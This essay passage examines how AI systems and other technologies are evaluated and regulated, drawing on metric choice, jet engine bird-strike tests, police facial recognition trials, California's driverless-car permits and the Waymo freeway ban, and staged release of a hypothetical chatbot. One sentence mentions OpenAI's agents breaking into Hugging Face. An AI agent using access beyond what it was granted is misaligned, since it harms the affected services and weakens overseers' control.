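The choice of score can even create the appearance of a sudden new ability, as research that Grill cites has shown. Suppose that three successive models get each digit of a sum right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time, and that each answer has ten digits. If errors are independent, the share of answers that are entirely right is the digit score raised to the tenth power:

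| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.1% |
| Second | 80% | 11% |
| Third | 95% | 60% |

Models' progress in addition looks steady when evaluators count correct digits, but sudden when they count only fully correct answers. Both measurements are accurate, though an accountant would have good reason to prefer the second because accounting requires the whole answer to be right.

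Even a good score may not measure what matters to the organisation using the system. Hansen and Luitse (2024), in *The Politics of Machine-Learning Evaluation*, mention a news recommendation system that editors decided not to use, mainly because the accuracy score did not cover what they saw as their duty to the public interest, rather than because the system predicted poorly.

Grill's language suits broad labels such as "general" or "reasoning" better than narrow abilities with a clear outcome. For example, OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without anyone first agreeing on a definition or accepting a benchmark. People can still argue about what the attack shows about the agents' intelligence or motives.

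### What controlled tests still establish

Few of these writers claim that regulators can learn nothing from laboratory tests, and their examples don't support that claim. Downer thinks tests bring engineers closer to knowing how a machine will perform, though never to complete knowledge, and observes that aircraft routinely swallow birds without trouble. An engine that explodes when it ingests one chicken in a test has a serious problem, even if people disagree about how well the test represents a strike by starlings.

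A calculation can separate what a test establishes from what people have to judge. Suppose that the dosing tool has handled 3,000 test cases without an error. By the rule of three, its error rate for patients like those in the test is probably below 1 in 1,000. But 10% of the patients on the ward are of a kind that the test left out. If the company knew nothing about how the tool would treat them, it would have to allow for an overall error rate as high as

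0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

or about 10%. Ten times as many clean cases would reduce this only to 10.01%. Nobody would expect the tool to get every one of those patients wrong, but that confidence comes from knowledge of drugs and software. The first part of the sum depends on counting, and the second on judging how much the missing patients resemble the others.

Some judgements of similarity are also better than others, and people can check them against what happens. OpenAI's simulations with old conversations correctly predicted the direction of most large changes in a model's behaviour after release, which gives the company some reason to trust the next forecast of the same kind. The missile engineers could never make such a check, and nobody can make one for an AI catastrophe that has not yet happened. STS arguments therefore weaken confident claims about rare events in unfamiliar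 conditions much more than they weaken a count of common errors in a familiar job.

### Regulating without a natural threshold

Regulators may still find this argument exasperating. They have to decide whether a product can go on sale, and knowing that every test depends on disputed judgements does not help them choose between testing with a four-pound bird and an eight-pound one. Anyone can also use the argument to reject a result they dislike, whether they are a campaigner objecting to a test that a model passed or a developer objecting to one that it failed.

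The best answer is that tests never supplied the threshold. In 2007 the FAA tightened its bird tests for large new engines. AINonline's *Bird-ingestion Test Requirements Amended* (2007) traces the change to observations that bird patterns near airports were shifting, so a test could become less realistic even if the engines stayed the same. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted a worst-case test, objecting that flocking birds can weigh more than the eight pounds the rule was based on. The FAA disagreed because it aimed to control how often birds caused catastrophic engine failures across the world's fleet.

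No experiment could have shown that the FAA should aim for an acceptable accident rate instead of the worst case, so officials had to choose, give their reasons and be ready to change their minds. Fifteen months later, Canada geese brought down US Airways Flight 1549 in the Hudson River, though everyone survived. The aircraft's engines were older than the rule, so the accident did not show whether the new limit was right. According to Aerospace Testing International's *FAA proposes new engine test for bird ingestion*, the agency later also proposed testing engines with medium-sized birds that reach the core, which the existing rules did not cover.

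An AI regulator could work in the same way. It could set a pass mark and require the developer to state how the test resembles the intended use, who made that judgement and what evidence would overturn it. The dosing tool might pass for adults on wards with a standard table layout, and would need a new decision if hospitals wanted to use it for children. The pass mark would still depend on judgement, but other experts would have a specific claim to challenge.

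Downer describes a further response, "second-order" regulation, in which the regulator assesses the people who make the judgements. The FAA lacks the detailed knowledge to check every system in a new aircraft, so it appoints experienced engineers employed by the manufacturers to do much of the checking. It then concentrates on whether these engineers are competent and honest. By 1993, government auditors estimated that the agency was delegating 90% to 95% of its regulatory activities.

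A regulator that relies on a manufacturer's engineering culture faces an obvious conflict of interest. Defenders answer that manufacturers want safe aircraft because crashes ruin sales, as McDonnell Douglas found after a series of accidents involving its DC-10. But companies also face pressure to finish on time. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had failed to bolt it in properly. Downer sees this as a sign that Boeing's engineering culture had declined, and such a decline weakens regulation that depends on the manufacturer's culture.

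Aviation's example may be hard for AI regulators to follow. A plane crash is public and expensive for the manufacturer, but many of Larch's mistakes would be neither. Airliners also became reliable because their makers passed up attractive innovations and kept to familiar designs for decades. Because AI developers replace their models several times a year, much of what people learn from using one model may not apply to the next.

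## Trials in public: facial recognition and driverless cars

Public trials of facial recognition and driverless cars are both tests and real uses. Police testing facial recognition on a crowd can arrest the people it finds, and a driverless taxi on a test run through a city can injure a pedestrian. Such trials fit badly into a law with separate rules for testing and deployment. If officials apply the testing rules, the people affected may lose protections they would have against a finished product. But applying the deployment rules may mean demanding evidence that only the trial can provide.

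### Four police trials

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a "watchlist" of photographs, and alerts an officer when two faces look sufficiently alike. Yeung and Li (2025), in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, compared trials in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. All four scanned members of the public, but they differed in whom they were looking for:

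| Trial | People on the watchlist | Consent | Police action | What the trial could measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2016–2019 | People the police wanted to find | None | 27 interventions, 9 arrests | Whether an alert was correct, but not how many people the system missed |
| South Wales, 2017–2020 | People the police wanted to find | None | Officers stopped people after alerts | The same as in London |
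| Berlin, 2017–2018 | 312 volunteers, later 201 | From the volunteers, though other passengers passed the same cameras | None | Correct alerts, false alerts and misses |
| Nice, 2019 | Volunteers, only eight of them in the identity check | From the volunteers, and from visitors who chose that entrance | None | Accuracy at a controlled gate, for very few people |

In London, facial recognition cameras scanned about 18,260 faces over ten trials. Officers acted on alerts to approach someone 27 times, and had the right person ten times. After one mistaken alert, five plain-clothes officers led a 14-year-old black boy in school uniform by the wrists into a side street. During the first few trials, people had no way to avoid the cameras. In a later one, police fined a man for disorderly behaviour after he covered his face.

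The ten correct matches don't show how good the system was at finding wanted people. If only ten people on the watchlist walked past the cameras, it found all of them, but if 100 did, it missed 90. The police could not tell which had happened, because nobody knew how many of them had walked past unnoticed.

The Berlin trial was designed to avoid this problem. Volunteers at Südkreuz railway station carried transmitters that showed when each was near a camera, so the researchers could count how often the system missed them. The German interior ministry announced an accuracy of 80%, but Yeung and Li cite an analysis that puts the success rates between 12% and 65.8%. Nobody had told the volunteers that the transmitters also recorded their speed and the temperature, so their consent was less complete than it looked.

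Nice's three-day trial of facial recognition at its carnival had only eight volunteers in the identity check, too few for the city government's claim of success to mean much. Even if the system had recognised all eight, a failure rate of 31% would still have been plausible.

Berlin and Nice tested what Yeung and Li call functional performance, meaning whether the software matches faces correctly. London and South Wales could in principle have tested operational effectiveness, meaning whether the whole arrangement of cameras, lists and officers helps the police do their job. That is more useful to know, and it can't be tested with volunteers. But the British trials were poorly designed to test it. Far more officers stood near the cameras than would on an ordinary day. The London watchlists varied from 42 people to 2,401, which made the trials hard to compare. One trial took place in a shopping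 centre some distance from where local crime was concentrated.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which evaluated the London trials for the police, nevertheless concluded that the technology would help police stop dangerous people. In 2023 it also reported that, at the best setting, the software would wrongly match about one person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 against a list of 1,000. If 60,000 people passed the cameras in a day, there would be about ten false alerts with the longer list and one with the shorter. These rates are low, and Gikay (2025), in *Policing Facial Recognition*, calls for a more honest debate that deals with misconceptions as well as risks. Still, a low rate of false alerts does not show that the police catch more criminals, or that an officer will treat a wrongly matched person properly.

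### Conditions for a responsible trial

Yeung and Li argue that a trial outside the laboratory should be epistemically, ethically and legally responsible. Epistemic responsibility means that the trial can produce reliable knowledge. Its organisers should state its purpose, choose a setting and method that suit it, and decide beforehand what they will measure and what result will count as success. If they choose the measure of success afterwards, they can nearly always find one on which the technology did well.

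Ethical responsibility means protecting the people the trial affects, typically by asking for their informed consent. Legal responsibility means working out, before the trial starts, whose rights it will interfere with and whether the law allows that. Ed Bridges, a privacy campaigner whose face police cameras had probably scanned, sued South Wales Police, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of facial recognition had been unlawful. The force's rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. Its assessment of the effects on privacy was inadequate, and it had relied on the supplier's assurance that the software was not biased, although it could not check the training data.

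These trials took place before the EU's AI Act, which now requires a plan and usually consent for real-world tests of high-risk systems. Yeung and Li welcome those rules but see a serious omission. Unlike drug laws, the Act does not seem to require proof that a system does any good. They cite the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who observed that most published evaluations of medical and policing algorithms test only accuracy on stored data, the equivalent of the first phase of a drug trial, and that very few check whether the system does more good than harm in practice.

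A drug company has to show a benefit because its product may have side effects. The same reasoning applies to a system that scans thousands of people who are not suspected of anything. It applies less well to a harmless product that people choose to use, such as an app that suggests recipes.

### California's three permits

California does not try to fit driverless cars into two stages. Since 2018 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The rules introduced that year require different evidence for each:

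| Permit | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | It has tried the cars under controlled conditions like those on the roads it will use, trained its test drivers and arranged $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover |
| Testing without a driver | The cars can drive themselves in the chosen area, a remote operator can communicate with them, and the police have instructions for dealing with them |
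| Deployment | The cars record data about crashes, they stay within stated roads and conditions, and the company's tests have satisfied it that they are safe |

A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

The steps give officials several chances to refuse, but the company certifies most of these points itself. The 2018 rules also set no maximum crash rate for moving to the next step. Such a limit would have been hard to enforce, because test fleets drive too few miles to measure deaths. But without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has earned its next permit.

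The DMV can also move a company back to an earlier stage. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked down, and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, but let it continue testing with safety drivers. If there had been only two stages, officials would have had to either leave the cars on the road as they were or stop the programme.

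### Waymo loses the freeways

In November 2026 the DMV withdrew Waymo's permission to run driverless cars on freeways. Waymo already had its deployment permit and was carrying the public on freeways and city streets when its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones on Bay Area freeways. A widely shared video also showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from 11 November, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

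The restriction applies to both Waymo's driverless-testing permit and its deployment permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore can't keep driverless cars on the freeway by classifying the trips as tests. Neither permit covers testing with a safety driver, so Waymo can presumably still collect evidence with one in the car.

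Waymo also stopped using freeways in the rest of the country, where California's order has no force. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The pause was the second in 2026 caused by problems on freeways. California's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

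Waymo's good crash record could not show whether its cars were ready for freeways, because the company's comparison with human drivers left freeways out. The DMV did not wait for statistics before acting on incidents that, by Waymo's account, had injured nobody. Acting on near misses is sensible when the next incident could kill a road worker, but it works only for failures that are easy to see, such as a taxi in a construction zone.

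### What street trials leave out

California's permits deal mainly with what a car does, while *Co-existence or displacement* (Marres, 2020) examines what trials require of everyone else on the road. It draws on visits between 2016 and 2018 to trials in Greenwich, Milton Keynes and Coventry. The organisers had said the vehicles would learn to "get along" with other traffic.

In practice, the organisers of driverless vehicle trials often kept other traffic away. In Coventry they fenced off a stretch of road in the city centre. In Greenwich they built a separate path for a driverless shuttle, which took a riverside lane from cyclists. They watched the path by camera and did not run the shuttle when the path was too crowded. In Milton Keynes a marshal asked Marres to get out of the way of a driverless pod. When Marres asked whether the pod could not detect pedestrians, the marshal said it was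 carrying important guests.

Any of these precautions may be reasonable for an early prototype, but the trial's results may not hold after the fences are removed. If the fences remain, cyclists and pedestrians bear part of the burden of making the shuttle work, and no measure of its performance includes that burden.

Marres also points out that the trials tested whether a vehicle could deal with obstacles, although sharing a road depends on people and vehicles adjusting to one another. At a demonstration of a warning system for emergency vehicles, Marres asked how drivers would make room for a fire engine if some cars had received the electronic signal and others had not. The engineer answered that every car would eventually have to have the system. The trial did not test conditions in the years before then, when only some cars will have it.

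To study these adjustments, Marres and colleagues took over a driving simulator in 2016 and asked engineers, designers and officials to label the scene with concerns that people had raised on Twitter. One participant put a cardboard old lady in the back seat, with a note suggesting that being driven by a machine could carry a stigma. The exercise can help identify problems that a trial should look for, but it can't show how common they would be. A regulator could get firmer evidence by measuring how many cyclists changed their route during a trial, how much longer pedestrians waited to cross, and how many people stopped using the street.

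The problem seems to have continued after the first trials. Marres (2025) reports in *Do automated vehicle trials test society?* that testing in the West Midlands still centred on the vehicle. Some British experts could imagine testing social effects only in a simulator, while residents had to cope with trials that had not yet brought any demonstrable benefit.

### Van de Poel's conditions for experiments on society

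If people other than the customers bear some of the risk, the customers' consent is not enough. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, follows Krohn and Weyer in treating the introduction of a technology as a social experiment whenever people have little practical experience with it. A technology can be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. People have run nuclear power stations for decades, for example, but have hardly begun to learn about storing the waste for 10,000 years.

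Medical researchers deal with such risks mainly by asking each participant for informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this rarely works for technology. Nobody can identify everyone a driverless car might hit, and if each of them had to agree, any one person could block a technology that helped everyone else. It is also impossible to tell people about risks that nobody has discovered yet. Van de Poel therefore returns to four broader principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Van de Poel derives sixteen conditions from these principles and from three codes for research on human subjects.

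Suppose that Larch's developer releases it first to forty firms and then, as a hosted service, to the public. The sixteen conditions, with related ones grouped together, apply to that release and to the London police trials as follows:

| Conditions | London police trials | Staged release of Larch |
|---|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Partly met: volunteers could have shown the software's accuracy, but not its value to officers | Met only if the developer has finished its tests and simulations |
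| Monitoring that respects privacy | Weak: nobody could count the people the system missed | Possible, but logs are private and some customers' data are off limits |
| Ability and willingness to change or stop | Able to stop, but no result was set that would end the trials | Able to stop while Larch is hosted; willingness depends on the developer |
| Containment and deliberate scaling up | Each trial covered one place, but some watchlists grew very long | Good, if each stage is much smaller than the next |
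| Flexibility, no lock-in, and no loss of resilience | Police could still work without the cameras | At risk if hospitals can no longer work without Larch |
| Reasonable hope of benefit, and clear responsibilities | Benefit plausible; the police ran the trials and decided what came next | Benefit plausible; responsibility divided between the developer and the firms |
| People know, can influence the trial and can withdraw | Poor: the first trials offered no way round the cameras | Good for users; poor for patients and job applicants |
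| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | No specific approval; police relied on their general powers | None, unless a law requires it |
| Protection of vulnerable people, fair shares of risk and benefit, and repair or compensation of harm | Doubtful: some lists included "vulnerable" people, and a wrong stop can't be undone | Depends on the firms, their safeguards and the courts |

Releasing Larch in stages does well on containment, which is largely under the developer's control. It does worse on the conditions that protect people who never chose to use Larch. An applicant rejected by a recruiter's software can't withdraw from an experiment they don't know about. The London trials had a similar weakness, although passers-by could at least see the police van and the signs.

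Van de Poel warns against using the conditions as a checklist. Each is an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, and people may need to revise the conditions as they gain experience. The conditions can also conflict. The fences in Coventry contained the risk but limited what people could learn from the trial. Closer monitoring of Larch would reveal more faults, but it would also mean reading more of what patients and their doctors had written. Somebody has to resolve such conflicts, which is one reason the conditions include democratic approval.

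### Steps and labels

A strong argument for granting permits in steps is that exposure can grow as the evidence does, so officials don't have to predict everything before release or wait until everyone is exposed. The rule of three gives a rough guide to how fast exposure should grow.

Suppose that people use Larch *N* times a day for *T* days without a serious failure. The upper bound on its failure rate is then about 3/(*N* × *T*). If the next stage allows *k* times as many uses a day, the number of failures each day could be as high as

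*k* × *N* × 3/(*N* × *T*) = 3*k*/*T*

*N* cancels out, so the bound depends only on the size of the expansion and the number of days without a failure before it. After 30 days without a failure, a tenfold expansion could bring up to one failure a day, and a thousandfold expansion up to 100. A regulator who could tolerate one failure a day, but not 100, should therefore prefer several small expansions to one large one.

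The rule applies only to more of the same kind of use, so a new kind of use needs its own first step, however good the earlier record. Waymo's move from city streets to freeways was a new kind of use, and even millions of error-free city miles could not have established an upper bound on its errors in freeway construction zones. The same would be true if Larch went from answering doctors' questions to answering those of frightened patients.

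Critics of public trials fear that calling a deployment a "trial" can remove the duties that go with deployment. London's facial recognition trials support their case, because the police made arrests during them and then, in January 2020, announced permanent use without referring to what the trials had found. Yeung and Li suspect that the word "trial" served to calm the public while people got used to the cameras. *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute*, from Tech Policy Press, describes a 2026 High Court ruling on the London force's policy. The court considered the policy in general, rather than what had happened to the man who brought the case, and left the political choices to others. So ten years after the trials began, the police still wrote most of the rules for their own use of facial recognition.

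A company may prefer not to call its cars tests. *The politics of scaling* reports that, before its fatal crash in 2018, Uber had refused to mark its self-driving cars as "test vehicles" and had lost its licence to operate in San Francisco. *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024) discusses the related problem of regulatory arbitrage, in which experimenters choose places with weaker rules. Requiring permits can protect a state's own streets, but it may also send the riskiest tests elsewhere.

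Both abuses are possible because the duties that apply depend on the label. California reduces the problem by attaching duties to what the car is doing, such as driving with nobody at the wheel, and by letting someone other than the company withdraw its permit. The London police did not have to satisfy any such outsider before each new trial. *How Tech Trials Put Society to the Test* argues more broadly that trials turn society into a testing ground while dismantling the conditions for judging technology from the standpoint of social life (2025). That criticism fits trials whose organisers choose what to measure and decide whether they have passed, but it fits less well when officials can take a company's cars off the freeway within weeks.

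California's scheme would be harder to apply to chatbots. The DMV can name a road and count the cars on it, but a regulator could not so easily confine Larch to one kind of question. The regulator could still limit the number of users, the tools Larch may operate and the professions that may rely on it, and could require the developer to state in advance which failures would return Larch to an earlier stage. At present, the developer of a general chatbot usually chooses its own stages and can skip one if a competitor is about to launch.
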